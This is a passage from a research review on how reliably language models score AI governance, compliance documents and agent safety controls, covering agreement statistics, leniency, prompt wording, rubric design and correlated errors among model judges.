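The model and the industry auditor could have matched on at most 22 scores of 4 and one of 5, which is 77% agreement. Chance alone would give 71%, so kappa can't exceed 0.19. The auditor gave 5s only to supplier components and continuous monitoring, which the model scored 4 in this set, so kappa was at most 0.08. Giving every control a 4 would have matched the auditor at least as often as the model did. With the logged scores the ceilings are higher, at 0.34 and 0.28, but still low.

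Kappa can be low despite close agreement when most scores fall at one level, so these figures don't show that the model scored badly. They show that the bank's case can't be used to distinguish a model that reads the evidence from one that gives a 4 to anything well presented. A kappa for all 90 controls would be much higher, mainly because Bhaladhare designed the three organisations to differ widely in maturity.

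Other researchers would also struggle to repeat the test exactly. Bhaladhare describes adding two scoring rules to the prompt after early trials, including one that monitoring data without alerts could score no higher than level 2. The full prompt printed in the thesis contains neither rule.

### Ten models and the EU AI Act

Marino and colleagues ran a larger test with clearer methods, but on a different question. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to show that the systems comply before selling them. Raters scored excerpts from the technical documents a provider might prepare for this, from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). The scale is ordinal, like a maturity scale, but a 3 means the rater is unsure whether the system complies, whereas a 3 on a maturity rubric means a formal, working procedure.

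Real documents of this kind are rarely public, so GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the 120 excerpts. It first described fictional AI systems for eight uses, including credit scoring, exam monitoring and gas supply. It then proposed subtle ways each system could breach one of five articles, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it wrote the matching documentation, with a third of the excerpts steered towards compliance.

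Six people with legal training scored the excerpts: two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student. Three of them read each excerpt, for about 20 minutes each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which the researchers call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two raters. On average, one scored 0.917 of a level lower than the others and one scored 0.600 of a level higher. Alpha rises to 0.786 without these two raters, but the researchers kept their scores to avoid choosing raters after seeing the results.

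The experts disagreed most about data and about accuracy and security. Their widest gap was over risk management in a credit-scoring system, which one expert scored 1 and two scored 5.

Ten models then scored the same excerpts, with the relevant article in the prompt. The researchers compared each model with the median of the three expert scores:

| Model | Quadratically weighted kappa | Average gap from the median expert | Same score | Model higher | Model lower |
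|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 | 58% | 17% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.15 | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.49 | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.11 | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.19 | 38% | 21% | 41% |
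| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.26 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 | 44% | 54% | 2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score differed from the median expert's on 40% of the 120 excerpts, but by more than one level on only seven. A weighted kappa of 0.863 doesn't make it obvious how often the scores differed.

Weighted kappa is also higher because the excerpts vary widely. The experts used the whole scale, with 56 scores of 1 and 111 of 5. If the excerpts had been more alike, with a score variance of 0.5 instead of about 2.1, the same errors by Gemini would have given a kappa of about 0.45.

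### Leniency and the "harsh" prompt

Half of the models scored higher than the median expert on average, and half scored lower. Some were much more lenient than the experts. OpenAI's o3 mini, for example, scored 54% of excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. GPT-4o ranked the excerpts in nearly the same order as the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.842, close to Gemini's 0.856. But it scored almost half a level too high on average, so its kappa was well below Gemini's.

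The standard prompt asked for "rigorous but fair" scores, and Marino and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with a prompt that asked for critical, "harsh but fair" scores. The average signed difference between its scores and the experts' fell from 0.46 to 0.13, but the other measures worsened. Weighted kappa dropped from 0.775 to 0.722, rank correlation dropped from 0.842 to 0.791, and the average size of an error rose from 0.56 to 0.64 levels.

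If the harsh prompt had lowered every score equally, the excerpts would have stayed in the same order. The lower rank correlation shows that it marked some excerpts down more than others, and not the ones that the experts thought were worse. The average gap alone would make the new prompt look like a success, so a study that adjusts a model's tone should check the size of its errors as well as their average.

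*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers can bring a model's scores onto the human scale afterwards by subtracting a correction factor or multiplying by one. This shifts the level of the scores but keeps their order. However, the correction needs a sample that people have already scored, and it may not suit a different model or kind of document. The experts must also agree on how strict to be, and in *AIReg-Bench* two of them were about one and a half levels apart.

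GPT-4o, Grok 3 mini and o3 mini all scored too high, but they agreed closely with each other. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.92 with Grok 3 mini and 0.87 with o3 mini, compared with 0.775 with the median expert.

Marino and colleagues also removed the text of the law from GPT-4o's prompt, leaving only the article's number. Kappa fell to 0.654 and the average gap grew to 0.58. Training on legal texts did not make up for small size. Saul, a family of open models fine-tuned for legal work, reached a kappa of 0.183 with 7 billion parameters and 0.596 with 54 billion.

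### Why the median expert is easier to match

The kappa of 0.863 with the median expert is much higher than the experts' alpha of 0.651 with one another, and much of the difference comes from using the median. One expert's score reflects the document, that person's strictness and some random error. Taking the median of three scores limits the effect of one unusually strict or lenient expert. In the credit-scoring case, the experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5, so the median is 5 and the harsh score has no effect. If the experts' errors are normally distributed, the median's error variance is only about 45% of a single expert's.

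A rough calculation shows how much comparing scores with the median of several experts, rather than with one expert, raises the correlation. Suppose that any two experts' scores correlate at 0.65, and that independent errors of equal size account for the rest. A fourth expert of the same quality would then correlate at about 0.72 with the median of the other three. A judge who made no errors would correlate at 0.81 with one expert and 0.90 with the median. Gemini's 0.856 is well above the fourth expert's 0.72. But without the two biased raters, the correlation between experts is roughly 0.79, and a fourth expert would reach 0.84, only slightly below Gemini.

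Marino and colleagues tested this more directly by checking whether a model could replace one of the experts. For each expert, the test compares the model's scores and that expert's scores with those of the other experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an adequate substitute for all three experts, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two of the three. The other seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were not adequate substitutes for any. The test used only 60 excerpts and three experts, so one expert's habits could change a result. The test is still the best evidence that some models from 2025 could do a legal annotator's job on these excerpts.

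### What the excerpts leave out

The excerpts are easier to judge than a real evidence pack because their faults are described in the text. Marino and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini not to create breaches that depended on lies or missing details in the documents. In one example, the provider of a road safety system reports that less than 12% of its incident data comes from outlying districts, which have about 35% of the road network, and that its attempts to correct this fell short. The three experts scored this excerpt 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini scored it 3.

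The documents in *AIReg-Bench* state the breach, so the rater only has to judge how serious it is. A governance assessor often has to decide whether a practice exists at all. That question accounted for seven of the 12 disagreements between two human assessors in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Bhaladhare's model and assessors also differed most over missing documents. *AIReg-Bench* doesn't test this, so its high kappas are evidence that models can apply a legal requirement to a frank description, but not that they can recognise an incomplete one.

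The experts found the excerpts realistic, with a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5. But each excerpt covers one article, and real assessments often involve several rounds of questions and answers. Marino and colleagues call for tests that use real documents and more than one round of questions.

### Real documents and newer models

No rerun of *AIReg-Bench* with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The closest evidence on newer models comes from a different task. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded AI systems' answers to safety tests, as evidence under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each model agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Claude refused to score 12 of the sampled answers, so its comparison rests on fewer cases. If a model refused to score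 a control in an audit, someone would have to decide whether to leave the control out or give it a 0.

Results on real documents are more mixed. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), models and three people scored how closely pairs of AI safety policy documents matched on topics such as red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) and education. The people mostly agreed to within one level on a five-point scale, while the models' scores differed from the human consensus by an average of 1 to 2 levels. The researchers attribute this to the lack of worked examples and a detailed rubric in the prompt, which is plausible but untested. An error of that size would make a maturity score useless, since it could turn a 2 into a 4.

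*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an even worse result on documents that people had written at work. Pairs of trained raters graded the same documents as a model, without seeing its scores. The raters' weighted kappa with each other was only 0.21. The model's was −0.40 with one rater in each pair and −0.21 with the other. The model scored generously, but generosity alone can't push a weighted kappa below zero, so it must also have tended to give its higher scores to different documents than the raters did. Because the raters agreed so little with each other, though, their scores are a poor standard, and the result reflects the grading task as much as the model.

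The avoidance of extreme scores that Bhaladhare saw at the bank also appears in *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (2026), which compared how a model and two people graded a local government AI system's answers. The researchers found no detectable difference between the model and the people on six of the seven qualities, such as relevance and user safety. Yet the model never used the lowest rating and favoured the middle of the scale. A comparison of overall levels can miss this pattern, because scores that are too high at the bottom and too low at the top can balance out. The missing lowest rating matters most to a regulator, because it most needs to find the worst organisations.

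*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* compared models' scores with reviewers' scores on real applications to two UK research funders, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for social science. The models' averages and spreads differed from the experts', so the researchers measured only whether the rankings agreed. Agreement among the reviewers themselves was generally higher at the engineering funder. A funder needs a ranking because it pays for the best applications until the money runs out, but an assessor deciding whether an organisation has reached level 3 needs the level itself to be correct.

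*PASTA* (2026) presents a tool for a task similar to Marino and colleagues'. It uses Claude Sonnet 4 to compare a description of an AI system with several laws at once. After a first pass removes irrelevant pairings, the model scores each remaining pairing of a section of the description and an article of law from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (critical violation). Its developers found that when one request contained more than about 15 pairings, the answers became shorter and less accurate and often left out key details of the policy. Bhaladhare's tool avoided this by making a separate request for each control. An organisation that puts a whole rubric into one prompt to save money may get different scores than if it had scored each control separately.

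## Repeat-scoring studies of language models

Bhaladhare's comparison with assessors used a single model score for each control, so it can't show whether the model would give the same scores again. Naik and colleagues ran the fullest test of this on a maturity rubric, in which panels of models scored the same software twice.

### How AgentStripes turns ratings into a level

AgentStripes assesses one released version of an AI agent, not the organisation behind it, but its scoring works much like that of a governance rubric. Three judges, each a separate run of a language model, read an evidence pack of documentation and code and rate 40 controls from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). One control covers whether consequential actions wait for a person's approval, and another whether the agent reports its failures. The judges must quote their evidence, and software checks that each quote exists in the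 cited file. The panel's rating is the median. If fewer than two judges give an acceptable rating, the control stays unassessed.

The remaining steps follow fixed rules. The software grades the strength of the evidence by where the quote came from. Documentation gets a credit of 0.50, code 0.70, the developer's own test runs 0.85, and tests by the assessor or an independent party 1.00. Each control's score is its rating divided by 3, multiplied by this credit. A control rated 3 on documentation alone therefore scores 0.50, slightly more than one rated 2 on code (0.47). The software then averages these scores, giving controls that could prevent more harm up to three times the weight of others, and awards one level for every 12.5 points out of 100. The eight levels run from 0 to 7 "stripes".

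Three gates then apply:

- **Basics:** the agent stays at level 0 unless it rates at least 1 on four controls, such as having a documented purpose.
- **Safety:** it stays at level 1 or below unless it rates at least 2 on every high-severity safety control that applies to it, including human approval and limits on how long it can run.
- **Demonstration:** it stays at level 2 or below unless test runs show that its safety behaviours work.

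Naik and colleagues assessed 30 public agent repositories without running the agents, so none could exceed level 2. They could determine the level for only 18, of which 17 were at level 1 and one at level 2. For 11 of the other 12, the panel had not assessed a control needed for a gate, and for the last, too few controls had ratings. Under the rules, such repositories receive the lowest level in their possible range, so nine were reported at level 0 although no panel had rated a basic control 0.

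### Same evidence, different evidence

Naik and colleagues compared panels three times. In two of the comparisons, a new panel received the same evidence packs as the first panel, once for all 30 repositories and once for eight of them. In the third, two versions of the software had prepared the packs for 22 repositories, and most of the packs differed between versions.

| Measure | Same packs, 30 repositories | Same packs, 8 repositories | Mostly different packs, 22 repositories |
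|---|---|---|---|
| Same level | 27 | 8 | 11 |
| Cohen's kappa for the level | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for control ratings | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Control results that changed | 14% | 13% | 25% |
| Kappa for whether a gate control had a rating at all | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

The result of 27 out of 30 is good, but there were only three levels, and two-thirds of the repositories were at level 1. The 95% interval for its kappa runs from 0.52 to 1.00. The first panel's judges could open files outside their evidence packs, and the records don't show whether they did. The second panel's transcripts show that its judges read only what they were given.

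When the packs changed, agreement on the level was no better than chance, even though alpha for the ratings was still 0.81. Alpha covers only controls that both panels rated. If one pack includes the file that limits how long an agent can run and the other omits it, alpha leaves that control out, but the safety gate becomes undetermined and the reported level can fall. A study that published only the agreement on ratings would not have shown that half the levels changed.

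Each pack could hold up to 90,000 characters, with limits of 14,000 per file and 6,000 for the main introductory document. Judges saw a median of 11 files, while the median agent folder held about 134 text files. The first panel left 22 gate controls unassessed across 15 repositories. In all 22 cases, the material the judges said they needed was in the repository but not in the pack. In 19 cases the pack lacked a code or data file, and in the other three the 6,000-character limit had cut off part of the introductory document.

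To test file selection more directly, Naik and colleagues rebuilt the packs for nine repositories so that files whose names suggested a safeguard came first. This changed 23 of 54 safety results, while a new panel reading the original packs had changed only six. No repository's level changed, so the effect on levels is less certain than the effect on ratings.

Naik and colleagues propose either letting the judges request files, as a human assessor would, or ensuring that every pack contains the files behind each gate control. An organisation's evidence pack can also lack necessary files if a search tool chooses which policies the model reads. As in the field trials of assessors, it is easier to agree on scores for shared evidence than across two complete assessments.

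### Agreement on individual controls

Within the first panel, alpha was 0.85 across all controls but 0.76 for the six safety-gate controls. It fell below 0.667, the lowest value that Naik and colleagues accept, for ten of the 40. Gate decisions depend on whether judges agree that a control falls short, so the researchers also measured how often a second judge found a shortfall when one judge did:

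| Control | Alpha | Agreement on a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Runs have a limit | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Generated code runs in isolation | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Consequential actions need approval or other limits | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Untrusted input stays separate from instructions | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| The agent reports failures | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The judges agreed perfectly on whether a repository had a licence and a way to report security problems, which they could check by looking for specific files. They agreed much less on whether an agent reports its failures. Most agents record some errors somewhere, and a judge has to decide whether that is enough. Naik and colleagues plan to tighten the definition so that a record only the developers can see scores at most 1. A governance rubric is likely to have the same problem with controls such as incident escalation, where staff may record an incident without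 telling anyone who can act on it.

A low alpha doesn't always matter. The control on whether someone else can run the agent from its instructions had an alpha of 0.50, but 74 of its 80 ratings were 2s and none was low enough to fail the gate.

### Why the thresholds mattered more than the weights

If a panel lowers one safety control from 2 to 1 based on code, the agent loses about 1.2 points out of 100, or a tenth of a level, when all 31 established controls count. The other nine controls count only when they raise the score. But the safety gate then caps the agent at level 1, regardless of its other scores. In nine of the 30 repositories, a single rating below 2 kept the agent at level 1.

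Naik and colleagues recalculated the levels with 2,000 random combinations of weights, evidence credits and other settings, and the final level changed for at most one repository. Lowering the safety threshold from 2 to 1 changed the levels of 13 repositories, and raising the basics threshold from 1 to 2 changed nine. In a further set of combinations that also varied the thresholds, a typical combination changed ten levels, and the two thresholds explained nearly all the differences between combinations.

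In a rubric with gates, disagreement about the controls that feed the gates matters more than average agreement. Gates stop strengths from hiding weaknesses, but the results depend mostly on where the thresholds are set. Here the rubric's designers set them without outside experts and didn't calibrate them against harm. They also changed the rules after seeing results from the same 30 repositories, which moved the counts at levels 0, 1 and 2 from 0, 26 and 4 to 9, 20 and 1.

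The evaluation had no human raters, and all the judges whose scores it reports were Claude Sonnet models. It also doesn't link the levels to later failures or incidents. Naik and colleagues therefore advise against using the levels as certification or evidence of compliance, or to decide whether to deploy an agent.

### Consistent verdicts with changing reasons

An organisation that wants to challenge a score needs to know the reason for it, and that reason may be less stable than the score. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four models check 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements against yes-or-no questions. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small DeepSeek model. Each model scored each text 90 times, with the temperature set to 0 to limit randomness.

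On average, the models repeated their verdict more than 99% of the time, on both factual questions and matters of judgement. Shergadwala then grouped the explanations by similarity and measured what share of the 90 runs fell into the largest group:

| Question | Runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Is the review 200 words or shorter? | 19% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
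| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | 76% |
| Does it mention at least two project examples? | 96% |
| Does it use a required phrase about areas for growth? | 99% |

Reasons were most stable when the answer depended on specific words the model could quote, and varied most when the model had to count words or choose examples to support an impression. Shergadwala concludes that models often invent evidence to support a verdict of compliance, and recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check, such as counts and file formats.

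The figures probably overstate how unstable the reasons are. The method treats counts of 155 and 156 words as different reasons, although either supports the verdict that a review is under 200 words. It may also count two explanations as different when they make the same point in different words. The study did not compare verdicts with correct answers, so it can't show how often an unstable reason accompanied a wrong verdict.

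Ratings with several levels are harder to repeat than yes-or-no answers. In the AgentStripes rerun on the same packs, the two panels gave the same rating on 91% of the controls that both had rated. AgentStripes also checks that quotes appear in the cited files, which partly guards against invented reasons. The check found 99% of the first panel's 4,479 quotes, but nobody has tested whether the quotes support the ratings.

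### Partial credit for governance instructions

*Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, the April 2026 study whose three models differed so much in severity, shows what can happen when the judges come from different companies. The 34 files it covers tell AI coding agents how to work in a software project. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model scored each file on five principles:

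- a definition of success
- criteria for judging the work
- limits on scope
- rules for handling different kinds of information
- a final check

A file earned 1 for an explicit statement, 0.5 for an implied or vague one and 0 for none, for a maximum of 5.

Most of the disagreement was over how much credit to give for partial compliance. An instruction to review the changed files, for example, implies a scope but doesn't say what is off limits, so it should earn 0.5. The gap in average totals between Gemini and the strictest model comes to about 0.29 points per principle, more than half a scoring step. Claude scored 50% of the files below 2.5, GPT-5.4 47% and Gemini 15%.

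The study treats this gap as a sign that the scoring needs calibration, not as a threat to validity, because all three models found the same principle weakest. That is a fair defence of its conclusions about common gaps across the files, but it doesn't help the owner of a single file, which could pass with one model and fail with another. The pass mark is also unclear, because files below 3.0 are incomplete under the scoring guide, while the results use 2.5. Two of the three models had a median score of exactly 2.5, so the choice of cut-off affects many files.

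Some files contained little more than a link to another document. These scored 0 on their own but between 2.0 and 3.5 when the researcher followed the link. One link led to a missing page. A policy that refers to a separate procedure for human approval could lose marks in the same way if the scoring tool doesn't open the procedure.

### Randomness, model updates and file reading

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all variation between runs. Shergadwala cites an experiment by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs under settings meant to be deterministic. Averaging over many controls reduces this noise, but only if the errors on different controls are independent. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable links between a model's errors on different questions when it drew each answer separately.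 Links appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) or the same worked examples.

Correlated errors can make an average score much less reliable. Suppose that randomness gives each of 30 control scores a typical error of 0.4 levels. The average then has a typical error of 0.07 levels if the errors are independent, but 0.23 if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3. Although Ali tested benchmark questions rather than maturity rubrics, a cautious assessor would score each control in a separate call with a fresh seed.

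A model's provider can also replace it without changing the name that customers use. Naik and colleagues requested their judges under the general name "sonnet", and the transcripts later showed that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had written 87 of the 90 sets of answers and Claude Sonnet 5 the other three, all for one repository. They have not yet tested how an update affects the ratings. They store the evidence and the judges' answers, which let them replay the calculation and reproduce all 30 results. This works even if the original model is no longer available. An organisation that is scored every year could have both the old and the new model score an old evidence pack, to separate a change in its governance from a change in the model.

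Errors in reading files can look like poor governance, as happened with the Word documents in Bhaladhare's test. AgentStripes tells its judges to abstain if the answer could be in a file they haven't seen. This avoids a false 0 only if the judge can detect that something is missing, and a scan that has lost every second page may look complete.

### Agreement and shared mistakes

If three models agree that an organisation is at level 3, that is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation r carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

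effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, treating the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, making the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, and more complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

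Using models from different companies may add little independent evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared language models as judges of which of two AI answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as closely correlated across leading models from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

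Less capable models made mistakes that were less correlated with other models' mistakes. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate. A regulator shouldn't assume that the most varied panel is the most accurate.

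The study closest to maturity scoring is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, and it was higher for more accurate models. This figure probably overstates how much error the models share, because if the person who rated a résumé was unusually harsh, every model would appear to overrate it.

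Forecasting studies have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. But even excellent forecasters can have correlated errors, because two who both give an unlikely event a 10% chance will both be badly wrong if it happens. Kohli's result is more convincing because it uses 100 human answers to each question, although the task is far from governance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests, but didn't test, three causes of shared error: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar model designs.

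Shared instructions can cause shared errors too. Under the AgentStripes prompt, every judge had to give a 2 when nothing in an agent could violate a requirement, so an agent that could take no consequential actions earned a 2 for controlling them. The judges never received another rule, which limits optional safeguards to a 1 unless the developer has switched them on. Their agreement couldn't have revealed either problem, because they all had the same prompt.

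Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. For governance, that would mean evidence packs that several assessors have scored independently, including packs with missing documents, polished but empty policies, and good practices that are poorly documented. Cases on which the panel is unanimous should still go to human review, because at the accuracy Kohli measured, skipping it would let through about one wrong answer in eleven.

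## Experiments on rating scales, prompts and rubric wording

People who score governance with a language model usually can't change the model, but they can choose the rating scale, the prompt and the wording of the rubric. Researchers have tested these choices by varying one or two of them on the same material. Most of these experiments used essays, exam answers or expert tasks, so an effect may differ in size for governance even when its direction is the same.

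### The range of the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six models to score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks and included summaries, answers to open-ended questions and sentence pairs to rate for similarity. For each item, the researchers compared the students' average score with the models' average.

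| Scale | Agreement (intraclass correlation) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0 to 5 scale performed best, with an average gap of a little over half a point. With 150 items, the 95% interval around 0.853 runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.89, so its small lead over the 0 to 100 scale could easily be chance. The best scale also varied with the material, with 0 to 10 giving the highest agreement on open-ended answers and 0 to 100 on sentence similarity.

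Raters could give fractional scores such as 3.5 on every scale, so the experiment changed the range of the numbers but left the number of available scores almost unlimited. It therefore can't show whether six defined maturity levels work better than four.

The experiment gives a reason not to convert scores from one scale to another. When Li and colleagues put each model's three sets of scores on a common scale, the sets agreed almost perfectly on moral choices (0.96 on average) but much less on open-ended answers (0.74). If a tool scores controls from 0 to 100 and a company divides the results by 20, the resulting levels may differ from those the model would have chosen directly.

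### Model size, temperature and the expert persona

The choice of model mattered much more than the scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, agreement with the students was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Mistral 7B, a small open model.

Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, found a wider gap. Two medically trained raters assessed transcripts of 21 German medical students questioning fictional patients, scoring eight items from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini then scored the transcripts at two temperatures, with and without an instruction to act as an expert, for a total of eight combinations.

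GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters ranged from 0.41 to 0.57, close to the 0.45 between the two humans. GPT-4o mini's agreement with the human raters was below 0.20, although its four combinations agreed well with one another (0.60 to 0.81).

The expert instruction made the small model more lenient. At a temperature of 0.2, it raised the model's average score by 0.27 from 3.52, which was already above the human average of 3.19. Raising the temperature to 0.7 added about as much. The large model's average stayed between about 3.3 and 3.4 in all four combinations of prompt and temperature. The sample is small, but Bhaladhare's tool also uses a small model and tells it to act as an expert compliance auditor, so its developer should test the prompt without that line. Assigning a role, like the "harsh" prompt on legal documents, can shift scores without making them more accurate.

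Temperature matters less for agreement with people. Li and colleagues reran two models at four temperatures from 0.1 to 1. On the 0 to 5 scale, Llama's agreement with the students stayed between 0.74 and 0.77 and Gemini's between 0.78 and 0.82.

### Examples in the prompt

Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, tested how much detail a prompt needs. Aspiring school principals in Tennessee had explained, in short written answers and in interviews, how they would hire teachers. Six models scored 141 written and 93 interview answers ten times each with three prompts. The first prompt contained only the rubric, the second added scored examples, and the third also explained each example's score.

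Adding examples raised the models' agreement with the average human score by 0.07, and adding examples with explanations raised it by 0.10. The weakest models gained most. Amazon's Nova Lite's agreement on the quality of a written answer's reasoning rose from 0.40 to 0.60, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 gained little overall. Examples also made the models less lenient. Their average score for reasoning fell from 3.42 out of 5 with the rubric alone to 3.16 with explained examples, compared with a human average of 2.88.

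Rubin and Grissom also suggest that people can check a model by scoring only a small share of the answers. For the written answers, samples of 6% to 15% gave an agreement figure within 10% of the full result. But that is an average over 50 random samples, and a single sample can be far off. Fifteen per cent of the 141 answers is 21, and an agreement of 0.70 on a sample that size has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. A buyer who tests a governance tool on 20 evidence packs would face the same uncertainty.

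### Splitting a rubric into separate criteria

The research organisation RAND found that breaking a broad rubric into small questions often made scores worse. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues compared five methods on four tasks that experts had already scored. The simplest method put the whole rubric in one request, and two others split it. In one of these, the model answered yes or no to each item on a list in separate requests, and software added up the answers. In the other, OpenAI's o4-mini broke the rubric into sub-criteria, and the researchers used artificial examples to set the weights.

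The table gives the average error as a share of the scale for a large model and a small one.

| Task | How the rubric was split | GPT-4.1, whole rubric | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, whole rubric | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 school essays | Sub-criteria | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 18.0% |
| 596 answers to harmful requests | Sub-criteria | 9.8% | 23.5% | 13.3% | 38.7% |
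| 48 biology answers | List of items | 12.0% | 14.4% | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| 70 logs of AI agents ordering DNA | List of items | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

Splitting the criteria across separate requests clearly helped in only one case, when Haiku scored the biology answers, where experts had listed up to 22 items to look for in each answer. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one request.

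The poor results for sub-criteria are harder to interpret because o4-mini wrote the sub-criteria. The errors could come from splitting the rubric or from what o4-mini wrote. Results for the remaining two methods suggest that the wording is the problem. Asking a model to rewrite the rubric in more detail raised GPT-4.1's error on harmful requests from 9.8% to 43.6%. Automatically tuning the prompt on artificial examples raised GPT-4o's error on essays from 11.9% to 33.3%.

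RAND's main finding is that the whole-rubric method cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. That reduction is relative to weaker grading models, not to the other four methods.

### Who writes the criteria

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of who writes a rubric. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of AI answers, and the task is to pick the answer in each pair that people had preferred. For each request, experts wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. On a random sample of 100 pairs, two human evaluators and a Gemini model each chose using the experts' criteria and then using criteria that Gemini had written.

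| Evaluator | Correct with human-written criteria | Correct with model-written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Even skilled people did only slightly better than chance (50%) when they used model-written criteria. On the full benchmark, seven models scored between 47% and 60% with their own criteria and between 73% and 85% with the experts' criteria. Generating more model-written criteria didn't help, but Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% with just two criteria picked at random from the experts' lists.

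The models tended to miss conditions that the request left unstated. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts' criteria rewarded an answer that asked for the rate, while the model's criteria rewarded one that assumed 3% and calculated the savings. A model that drafts a governance rubric could make a similar mistake by rewarding a register that looks complete and ignoring whether anyone checked its entries.

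Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs in which the worse answer looked better, for example because it was longer or better formatted. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary material. But these hard cases are relevant to governance scoring, where polished documents that hide weak practice are a central problem.

Good criteria didn't remove every error. In one case, a model found that both answers failed a compulsory requirement but still chose the one that met more of the other criteria. If a maturity rubric has compulsory controls, software should apply the consequences of failing them.

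### Definitions and what they can't settle

Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, measured the effect of definitions more directly. Models placed Middle Eastern and North African political parties on 16 scales from −10 to +10, such as religious to secular state. Gemini and Grok first scored the parties knowing only what the two ends of each scale meant, and later scored them again with written definitions.

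The definitions moved scores by an average of 1.79 points, and 19% of scores moved by at least three. Some of that movement is ordinary variation between runs. But the average gap between the two models also fell, from 2.81 to 2.50 points across 187 pairings of a party with a scale. With eight models and 204 pairings, it fell from 2.43 to 2.12. Without the definition, one model scored Israel's Likud party +4 on commitment to liberal democracy because it takes part in elections. The definition made clear that the scale also covers how a party uses power, and the score dropped to −3, in line with the other models.

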